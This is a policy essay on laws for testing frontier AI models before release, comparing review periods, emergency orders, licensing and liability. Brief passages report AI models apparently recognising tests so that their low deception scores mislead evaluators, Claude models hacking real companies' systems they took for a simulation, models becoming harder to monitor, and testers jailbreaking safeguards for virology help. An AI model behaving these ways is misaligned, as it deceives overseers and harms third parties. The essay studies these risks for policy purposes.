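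Interviews show whether staff follow the written release procedure when a launch is running late. A developer may refuse some of the auditors' requests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a developer refuses without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do.

### Protecting the model and the company's secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful with this access. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design, as Charnock and colleagues note, and a malicious evaluator could use a version that never refuses requests to help plan a cyberattack.

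Most of the deeper tests don't require the developer to hand over the weights. Reviewers can run their own analyses through an interface to the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which reviewers write their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, reviewers can go to the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

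Contracts and professional penalties can address much of the remaining risk. In corporate mergers, "clean teams" see the other company's confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would give their own side an advantage. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may leak more know-how than auditors would, because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is plausible, but any leaks from auditors would add to those from employees.

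If the developer hosts all the testing, it can watch what reviewers ask and train its next model on the questions. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner, could protect both sides. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Until enclaves work at full scale, the EU's rule is a sensible substitute. It lets officials order the developer to stop logging their tests.

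Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed giving the government much more direct access. His July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a developer to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the files needed to run it. The text doesn't specify whether the NSA would get its own copy. A copy would keep the developer from watching the tests but would also give thieves a second place to steal the weights.

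The bill's access requirement doesn't cover training records or the developer's staff. This could make even the weights less useful, because finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model often takes weeks or months of trial and error. Without the developer's help, NSA staff might spend most of their 21 days looking for settings that its engineers already knew.

### How long reviewers get

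Warner also sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would have created an AI Safety Board and allowed 45 days for review, the longest period among recent US proposals. On September 29, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

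| Arrangement | Time for reviewers | Approximate working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | About a week | 5 |
| Warner's July bill | At least 21 days | 15 |
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | 20 |
| June executive order | Up to 30 days | 21 |
| AI Safety Board bill | 45 days | 32 |

The EU's 20 business days are about 28 calendar days, close to the 30 days in the June order. But the Code sets a minimum and the order sets a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for ten days would still be within the order's limit.

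Only the shortest period in the table describes how long outside testers actually got. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outside evaluators more than the Code's minimum. A legal minimum would therefore matter even if it did not exceed the EU's. The effect of each period also depends on whether the developer may release the model when time runs out.

### What more time buys

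In a review of one to three weeks, evaluators mostly run existing tests and tend to find only the obvious problems. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, build the software that lets it use tools, fix tests that break, and repeat tests with unclear results.

Part of any review is spent on work other than testing, so lengthening a review increases the testing time by a larger proportion. Suppose setting up takes three working days, writing the report takes two, and the developer needs three to reply. A one-week review is too short for even these eight days. Warner's July bill would leave seven working days for tests, the June order up to 13, and the AI Safety Board bill 24. Going from the 21 calendar days in Warner's bill to the 45 in the AI Safety Board bill roughly doubles the length of the review but more than triples the time for testing.

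A single large test can use up most of a short review. If each attempt at a long hacking task takes eight hours and evaluators can run 20 attempts at once, 300 attempts take five days around the clock. If a setup mistake invalidates all 300, repeating them takes another five days.

The 15-day difference between the June order's limit and the AI Safety Board bill's, though, would cost about $25 million per release if it delayed the launch, at the illustrative rate of $200 million for a four-month delay. Reviewers could avoid much of this cost by building and debugging their tests before the legal period begins, using the versions of a model that developers save during training. They would still have to repeat the main tests on the final version, because the model can change considerably in the last few weeks.

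Some questions take longer to answer than any of these periods allow. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system takes a few weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000. An audit with deeper access, internal documents and interviews across the company takes at least several months and costs $1 million or more. These costs are small next to a frontier developer's budget, but the longer audit takes too long to repeat before every launch. Reviewers should therefore examine the company's security, records and decision-making between releases, and use the period before a release to examine what is new in the model.

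### What a pass leaves open

Suppose reviewers have had enough time, and the model passes. In 300 independent trials, its safeguards never fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate is about 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 5%. So 300 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At ten million uses a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures a day.

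Most people who use a model aren't trying to do harm, so the number of dangerous failures could be much smaller. If the 1% applied to attempts at misuse, and one use in 100,000 were such an attempt, there would be 100 attempts a day and one would succeed, which is still far too many if success means getting help with a pathogen. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, evaluators would need to run about three million trials without a single success.

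Even three million trials might not be enough, because the calculation assumes that they resemble real use. An attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. Someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, and the failure rate for that prompt may be close to 100%.

A low score may also reflect poor prompts or too little effort by the evaluators rather than a lack of ability in the model. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only seven of 12 company policies stated an intention to test in ways that avoid underestimating a model's full abilities. A report of a pass should list the hours spent, the tools provided and any retraining attempted, because a pass after 1,000 hours of serious effort is much better evidence than one after an afternoon.

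Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception might have reflected awareness of the test more than honesty. In the hacking incidents of summer 2026, Claude models instead mistook real companies' systems for part of a simulation. Access to reasoning traces and activations can help evaluators spot both problems. That help may become less reliable, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

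Results can also become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn, because developers keep changing the system around a model. A new tool or a looser filter may greatly increase what users can do with the model, even when its weights stay the same. People outside the company also find new jailbreaks and write better software for running models as agents. Reviewers should state the conditions under which each finding holds, such as the available tools and filter settings, and the finding should lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

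### The biology trial

A model can also do well on a test of dangerous capabilities without being much use in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the rest to rely on the internet. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material.

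In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages represent only four or five people in each group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

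The models of that time did well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that such tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. It is weaker evidence that the help was harmless. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might get more or less from the same model.

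By December 2026 the models in the trial were about a year and a half old, so the result can't show that a current model is safe. A new trial of the same length would take longer than any of the review periods above, so reviewers will have to rely mostly on written tests and shorter laboratory exercises at each release. Governments could fund a large trial every year or so to find out how well these tests and exercises predict what people can do with a model.

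### Safety cases

No single test can show that a release is safe, but a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arguments for frontier models. A developer may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

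Take an online model that knows a lot of biology. Its developer might argue as follows:

1. Without safeguards, the model could help a novice with some steps of making a pathogen, according to tests of that version.
2. The filters stop nearly all such requests, according to outside testers who tried to get past them.
3. Staff close the accounts of people who keep trying within a day, according to the company's records.
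4. Thieves are very unlikely to get the weights and run the model without filters, according to a security inspection.

This layout is more useful to reviewers than a list of scores because it shows which claims to challenge and when to reopen the question. For example, if the developer later publishes the weights, the second, third and fourth claims no longer provide any protection, and the case fails even though the model hasn't changed.

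A safety case can look stronger than it is. If reviewers are 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all four are true. The developer also writes the case and chooses the evidence, so reviewers need enough access to check the claims themselves. Without that access, they have to take the company's word and learn little more from the case than they would from a press release.

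The law also needs to define "acceptable", or each developer will in effect set its own limit. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' safety policies, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Arguments that a model is unlikely to attempt harm are the weakest at present, since they depend heavily on behavior in tests that the models may recognize as tests. Stelling and colleagues also found that measures against loss of control were far less developed than the other safeguards.

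### Monitoring after release

Monitoring after launch gives reviewers far more evidence than they can collect beforehand. Suppose a developer checks a random 10,000 of its model's ten million daily uses. If safeguards fail in 1% of uses, the developer should find about 100 failures on the first day. If the rate is 0.01%, it should find about one a day, but in a pre-launch test with 300 trials it would most likely find none.

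The most harmful uses may still be too rare for random checks. If there were only 100 attempts at misuse a day, a daily sample of 10,000 would include one about every ten days. So developers also need automated systems that check all uses for suspicious requests, and a way for outsiders to report problems. Monitoring all use affects the privacy of ordinary users, so a law should limit who can read flagged conversations and how long the company keeps them.

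Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a developer's governance and security once or twice a year, responding to events such as new releases and incidents as they happen, and running continuous automated checks on a model's behavior and settings. Outside evaluators need continuing access for some of this. The EU Code of Practice already requires signatories to give them versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with reasoning traces, for monitoring after release.

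Monitoring can't undo the harms that justify review before release, and it is of little use for models with published weights, because people run them on their own computers. Tests before publication have to provide most of the evidence about those models, which is a good reason to allow more time for testing.

### Can a weak test do harm?

Critics worry that weak tests give developers and customers false reassurance. SecureWorld warns that approval without useful findings creates only "the appearance of oversight."

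A pass should give little reassurance. In the earlier illustration, a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous before the review. If the test detects 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.9%. If the test detects only 20%, a pass lowers it to about 1.7%, which should hardly change anyone's behavior. A warning from the weaker test is more informative because it raises the chance to about 7.5%.

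A weak test can be worth running for its warnings, provided people don't trust its passes too much. Suppose a test detects one dangerous model in five, and every warning prevents the harm. The test then does more harm than good only if its passes make the other four models more than 25% more harmful on average. That could happen if a developer removed a filter after passing, or if hospitals and power companies connected a model to their systems because the government had approved it.

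The danger depends partly on how reviewers word their findings. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who report that a three-week evaluation through an online interface found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Readers can see from this how long the auditors looked, what access they had and what they were looking for. A certificate with only the word "safe" on it would omit all of this. A law should forbid developers to advertise that a model is "safe" because it passed.

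## Decisions, deadlines and enforcement

Four American proposals differ on who decides what to do when reviewers find that a model gives serious help with making a pathogen. OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, the FRONTIER Act to the Commerce Secretary, and a bill that Anthropic drafted to a judge. Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until it had approval.

### OpenAI's blueprint and missed deadlines

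In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan reproduces with a critique. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block anything; the developer would decide, and would have to disclose CAISI's findings and how it had responded.

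A developer would have some reason to listen, since a published government warning would worry its customers and help anyone who later sued it. The design also avoids giving one official the power to block a release, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. But the blueprint is weakest against the greatest dangers, such as a pandemic, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo them.

The blueprint calls for a statutory deadline but doesn't specify one. If CAISI misses it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model "without penalty." Khan objects that the review would then matter least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

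The illustrative figures used earlier support a short extension but not a long one. Suppose reviewers are late with 250 of 1,000 models, and five of those 250 are dangerous. Each dangerous model would cause $10 billion in harm, and a finished review would prevent the harm from 30% of them. Releasing all 250 on time, without finished reviews, therefore costs 5 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $15 billion. Holding them for another 30 days costs $50 million for each of the 245 safe models, or about $12 billion. A 60-day extension would cost about $25 billion, more than releasing them on time.

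The right default also depends on the type of release. If the model is an online service, CAISI can finish its tests after launch and the developer can still act on the results, so the $15 billion overstates the loss. A finding that comes after the weights are public is nearly useless. A sensible law would let an online model go to a limited group of customers when the deadline passed, but make developers wait until the extension ended before publishing weights.

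### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
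2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.
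5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

An order can restrict a model without shutting it off, by covering only certain users, uses or channels, or by applying only while a particular safeguard is missing. It must state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the export-control directive in June.

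The deadlines have two flaws, which help opposite sides. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day, the decision is due on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses. If the hearing officer decided six days late, on day 46, no final order could follow, and the Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order without materially different facts. A dangerous model could then return to the market. Letting a court grant one short extension would fix this.

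The other flaw helps an official acting in bad faith. Until a final order follows, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A Secretary who let the provisional order lapse after 45 days would never have to defend it in court on any other grounds, even though 45 days is a quarter of the useful life of a model that will be out of date in six months.

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define the phrase. In federal contracting rules, it is the standard for temporarily suspending a contractor and means enough information to support a reasonable belief. A longer ban requires more proof. If courts applied the suspension standard here, the Secretary's burden would be fairly light. It would be even lighter in practice because the Secretary who issued the order, or someone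 the Secretary picked, decides the outcome of the hearing.

### Can a risk be imminent before release?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." This definition doesn't make clear whether the harm itself must be close or only the risk of it. A novice using a model might need six months to make a pathogen. If the harm must be close, officials could act only near the end of that time, when shutting off the model might no longer stop the person. If only the risk must be close, they might be able to act the day before a planned release.

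The wording favors the second reading, because "present or impending" describes the risk. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about hazardous waste, the Supreme Court likewise treated a threat as imminent if it existed now, even if its effects would come later. But federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024, so Commerce couldn't settle the question itself.

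Even on the second reading, the Secretary has to know a release is coming. The bill lets a developer publish its transparency report on launch day, so the government might get no warning. Two weeks' notice of a planned release would solve that problem.

Congress could borrow a clearer definition of imminent risk from workplace safety law, which treats a danger as imminent if it could cause death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it. An AI risk could count as imminent if the developer was about to do something that would make the harm impossible to prevent before the ordinary review ended. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would qualify.

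### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

IVOs would instead test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test accounts for the benefits lost by withholding a useful model, but because it compares totals, a model can pass despite a danger that would be easy to remove.

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the model passes easily. A $10 million filter that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm, but the test doesn't require it. It would be better to ask whether each precaution would prevent more harm than it costs. The present test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, although the people who would die in a pandemic may not be the ones who benefit from the model.

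The two tests can also give opposite results for the same model. The Secretary's finding doesn't involve benefits, so an emergency order could stop a model that passed the IVO's test. If a model failed the IVO's test but its risk wasn't imminent, the Secretary couldn't issue an order. The IVO would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to describe its response, but the bill itself sets no penalty for failing to carry them out. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Since a critical review is most likely to end in recommendations without an order, Congress should put the duty to make corrections in the statute.

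### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

In the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the company offered several ways to "block or deter" dangerous releases. An agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer failed to complete or publish the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
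- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant catastrophic risk, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The violation about time and access is a good idea, and the FRONTIER Act does not include it as a ground for blocking a release. It would let officials act against a developer for obstructing its evaluator, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

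Anthropic also listed optional safeguards against abuse. These could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. With this last limit, a lenient evaluator could leave the government unable to act even when its own intelligence was alarming.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would let a federal court halt an AI model. According to Stanciuc, the Commerce Department would have to convince the court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reported that an order could last 45 days.

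Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the bill didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who had found an imminent risk of mass death would presumably consider that harm anyway, but the one-sided instruction could matter in a close case.

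Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the power to halt a model needs guarding against abuse, but that too strict a standard would leave the power unused when it mattered. The company wanted courts to act quickly, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Cimino defended the damage thresholds as taken from California law but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

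Cimino also wrote that the bill wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. But Stanciuc says the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both can be true only if that bar is narrower than it sounds, so the next draft should specify which powers other agencies and officials would keep.

Mowshowitz found the comparison with workplace hazards unconvincing because a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue about it afterward. He also pointed out that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. His objection is hard to answer when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. It is weaker for an online model, where taking a few days to find a judge usually does less harm. Anthropic's own June framework included a compromise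 that would let the agency act first in an emergency, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

### How much proof?

Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is a demanding standard for a short halt. At the earlier illustrative rate, a 45-day delay costs about $75 million. If a dangerous model would do $10 billion in harm and the halt would prevent it, the halt is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.75%. The civil standard would require a chance above 50%, about 67 times as high.

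There are good reasons to require more than 0.75%. Officials can exaggerate, and almost any frontier model might meet such a low standard. But the harm from a wrongful halt grows with its length, so the burden of proof should too. A reasonable suspicion backed by specific test results could justify the first two weeks, while a halt of several months should need proof that the danger is more likely than not. The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by requiring only a preliminary determination for a provisional order and a full written finding for a final one.

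### Approval before release and limits on growth

Because the MONITOR Act requires approval, the developer would have to make the case for its model, and the reviewer wouldn't have to prove an emergency, or even act, to stop a release. This is the main attraction of licensing for anyone who doubts that officials would sign an emergency order against a powerful company.

Delay is the main drawback. Unless a licensing law sets its own deadline, general administrative law requires agencies to decide applications within a reasonable time and lets courts order a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed. Courts tend to be patient with agencies, and a judge would normally order the agency to decide the application, not to approve it. A developer could win such a case after its model had become obsolete. A licensing law therefore needs a firm deadline that can be extended once, briefly, and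 a fast appeal.

The SAFE AI Act draft bases its blocking power on government standards, which avoids some of the trouble with "imminent." Officials could object to a model because it failed a standard, without having to predict when a disaster would happen.

The draft would let CAISI order companies to observe limits on capability growth. These limits would address a danger that reviewing one model at a time can miss, since each new model might look only slightly riskier than the last. But they would be hard to enforce. Suppose the limit was a gain of 10 points a year on some set of tests, and a company's new model gained 15. The company can't easily remove the extra ability, so officials would have to keep the model out of use, and the company would have a reason to make its next model do badly on the tests. Limiting computing power in advance would be easier to check but would control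 capabilities less directly. Cimino wrote that Anthropic was still working out whether its chief executive's ideas about pacing could become policy language.

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act keeps a power to block models. Once its full text is published, the first provisions to check are the definition of "imminent," the 45-day limit and the ban on early court review.

### Day 31

Suppose a developer large enough for every rule to apply plans to release an online model on day 31, after a 30-day review. On day 28, the evaluator finds that patient testers can get past the safeguards and obtain detailed help with making a virus more contagious. The developer replies that the same information is in textbooks and that ordinary users would never find the prompts.

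| | What the developer may do on day 31 | What the government may do on day 31 | Who has to prove what | What comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release the model, and disclose the finding and its response | Recommend changes | Nobody has to prove anything before release | Lawsuits if the model causes harm |
| July FRONTIER Act | Release, unless the Secretary has served an order | Serve a provisional order | The Secretary must show adequate evidence at a hearing | Hearing, then court review of any final order |
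| Anthropic's leaked bill | Release, unless a court has issued an order | Petition a federal court | Commerce must convince a judge who owes it no deference | A court order of up to 45 days, or none |
| MONITOR Act | Wait for approval | Withhold approval | The developer must justify approval | A new application, or a lawsuit over refusal or delay |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill both give the evaluator up to 72 hours to warn Commerce of a finding that suggests an imminent catastrophe. An evaluator that used all that time would deliver its warning on day 31. The Secretary could still sign an order that afternoon, but government lawyers would have to prepare a petition, find expert witnesses and get before a judge. The law should require a short preliminary warning within hours, with the details to follow.

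If the Secretary served a provisional order on day 31, the developer would have until day 41 to request a hearing. The decision would be due by day 71, and the order would lapse by day 76. A first final order could then keep the model off the market until about day 166.

The textbook argument could decide the case under the FRONTIER Act, whose definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A recipe copied from a journal would probably be excluded. But a model that works out why a novice's experiment failed gives help that no textbook offers, even if every fact it uses is public. The evaluator should therefore record what the testers could and couldn't have found elsewhere.

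The dispute over prompts is easier to settle, because a second team could repeat the attack in a few days. Meanwhile, the best outcome might be a partial release. A FRONTIER order could allow this if the model refused advanced virology questions from anyone the developer hadn't vetted. Most customers would lose nothing, and the developer would have less reason to fight the finding. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI suggest this condition but not require it.

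### Penalties, liability and whistleblowers

A developer that violated an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. A company at the act's top revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, and it might treat a fine of 7% of its daily revenue as a business expense. The threat of up to 10 years in prison for willful violations would probably deter its executives more. Anthropic's framework would instead raise civil penalties for repeated violations and tie them to global revenue, which works better for companies of very different sizes.

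Liability applies after harm, when victims sue. The July bill shields licensed IVOs, but not developers, from most suits. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors," though Khan notes that this is a stance and not yet a legal standard. A statute would have to specify how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the rules is a full defense or only evidence of care. Under Anthropic's framework, compliance would give developers neither immunity nor a presumption in their favor. That seems right because a developer may know about dangers that the official tests missed.

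However, the threat of lawsuits can't replace the power to block a release. A company worth $100 billion that caused a $1 trillion disaster could pay for at most a tenth of the damage. It therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, which pre-release review is meant to stop.

Employees may be the only people who know that a developer gave evaluators a weaker version of a model or ignored a failed test. OpenAI and Anthropic both support protecting employees who report this. Anthropic would require anonymous internal channels and ban contracts that stop staff from going to the authorities. The July FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially but has no section against retaliation. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts to legislate, because finance laws and California's SB 53 could serve as templates.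 But the blueprint protects reports of "severe risks" without defining them, so employees would have to guess whether a concern counted.

### Legal limits on blocking and licensing

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic importance. An AI licensing scheme based on an old export law would be open to challenge on that ground. New legislation, such as the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, would avoid this problem.

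Due process usually entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, but not always in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close dangerous mines at once and hear the owners afterward. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders work the same way, although a developer might argue that a decision up to 40 days after the shutdown isn't prompt enough.

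Free speech is the least settled issue. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether model weights count as speech. If they do, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, would matter. It requires a government that licenses speech in advance to go to court quickly and prove its case, and allows only a brief restraint in the meantime. Anthropic's bill would easily meet those conditions. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review might not, and a licensing law that made developers prove their models safe might not either.

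The government would answer that it is regulating what a model does, not the ideas it expresses, and courts have applied a more lenient test to software on that basis. This argument is more convincing for a service that carries out tasks than for a researcher who publishes weights. So the power to block a release could be hardest to defend in court for published weights, where it is most useful. Drafters can reduce this risk with narrow technical criteria and prompt access to a judge.

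Using IVOs in licensing raises a separate problem, because courts are wary of laws that give government power to private bodies without real supervision. An official should therefore make the final decision and be free to disagree with the IVO. Fines are less of a problem. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury, but the FRONTIER Act would already have the Attorney General seek penalties in court.

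### Political misuse and powerless reviews

People who fear giving officials the power to block releases can point to what happened to Anthropic. EFF, a digital rights group, accuses the Trump administration of repeatedly singling the company out for arbitrary sanctions while minimizing regulation for the rest of the industry. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* observes that, on paper, the company had every reason to think it could release Fable 5 without explicit permission, although its political disputes with the administration suggested otherwise. A court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), but only about half a year after the dispute began.

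Officials who use their power unpredictably can also affect companies they never act against. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation, who expect arbitrary export controls to make developers "slow-walk new models."

The FRONTIER Act's main protection is that its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials tried to do so any other way. But officials could claim a different reason, such as foreign access, and the developer would have to prove the officials' real motive. This protection should cover every federal order that stops a frontier model's release on safety or security grounds.

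The clause would not cover informal pressure either. The bill requires the Secretary to notify Congress within three days of an emergency order, but not of a phone call asking a company to postpone its launch. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request rather than an order. Officials should have to put such requests in writing and send them to the same committees.

A review that can't stop a release also carries political risks. The government would appear to have approved a model that its own testers had warned about, and a disaster would bring enormous pressure for crude emergency measures. Anthropic's compromise guards reasonably well against both powerless reviews and vindictive orders. The Secretary could block a release alone for perhaps 14 days, and the order would then end unless the government won an extension in court. A developer facing a vindictive order would see a judge within two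 weeks, and a dangerous model would stay off the market in the meantime.

None of this helps if the Secretary refuses to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A White House could therefore favor a friendly company by ignoring an IVO's referral, which would be harder to notice than punishing an unfriendly one. The MONITOR Act guards against this better, because an official would have to approve the model openly. Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require the Secretary to answer each referral within 72 hours and give Congress written reasons for any refusal.

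## Whether an imperfect first law helps or hinders better ones

Congress could fix most of the flaws in the FRONTIER Act with short amendments, but a legislator voting on the final text can only accept or reject it. That text may have a vague safety standard, no budget for the office that enforces it, and a clause that displaces state laws. Supporters of such a bill usually call it a first step, which is a prediction that later legislators will improve it. Earlier safety laws give some evidence of when that happens.

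### The first-step argument

The case for passing a flawed first law has four premises:

1. The law does some good as soon as it takes effect.
2. Running it gives officials expertise and information they couldn't get otherwise.
3. Legislators can strengthen it later.
4. It doesn't block or delay something better.

If all four are true, the law is worth passing however far it falls short of the ideal. Each of them can fail, though.

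A first law may do less immediate good than it seems to if people feel safer than they are. After Congress passed the first national drug law in 1906, manufacturers printed "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" on their labels. The guarantee was the manufacturer's own and no official had tested the product, but many customers thought the phrase meant government approval. Officials eventually prohibited it. Lawmakers can very easily add a ban on such advertising, so false reassurance is rarely a reason to have no law.

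Learning on the job can turn into capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A weak law makes capture more likely, because officials who can't compel developers to hand over information depend on the developers' goodwill to get it. A weak law can also create a new interest group. If private evaluators earned $150 million a year from reviews, they would have a strong reason to oppose a later bill that gave the work to government staff.

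Inertia makes it hard for legislators to strengthen the law later. Congress has little time, and a problem looks less urgent once there is a law about it. Companies that have paid to comply with the first version will resist paying again to comply with a second.

A first law can also use up the political will for a better one, or bar states from passing one. In October, Hashim said the policy window for AI seemed wide open but warned that Anthropic's leaked bill could "slam it shut." A first law could instead help better ones pass, since a coalition that has won one vote may find the next easier to win.

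### How much delay is a weak law worth?

Suppose a strong law is worth S a year and a weak one W. Congress has a chance q of passing the strong law in any given year if it has passed nothing, and a chance r if it has already passed the weak one. The average wait for the strong law is then 1/q or 1/r years. Each year of waiting costs S without any law, but only S − W with the weak law in force. Passing the weak law is therefore better when:

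(S − W) / r < S / q, which is the same as r / q > 1 − W / S

In the earlier illustration, a weak first law was worth $45 million per release and an ideal one $138 million, so W / S is about 33%. On those numbers, a legislator should accept the weak law unless it cuts the yearly chance of the ideal one by more than about a third, for example from 30% to below 20%.

A weak federal law is less worthwhile if it pre-empts state laws. If the state laws it displaced were worth $20 million per release, waiting for a better law would cost $118 million per release without the weak law, instead of $138 million, and still $93 million with it. The weak law would then do more harm than good if it reduced the chance of a better law by more than about 21%. If the state laws were worth $45 million, as much as the weak law itself, any reduction in that chance would make the weak law harmful on balance.

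The formula treats the yearly chance of reform as constant, but that chance can stay near zero for years and then jump after a disaster, which is roughly what happened with US drug law.

### Drug law from 1906 to 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs but required no testing before sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that it covered false statements about what a drug contained but not false claims about what it cured. Congress extended the law to those claims the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud customers, which was hard if the seller claimed to believe in the product.

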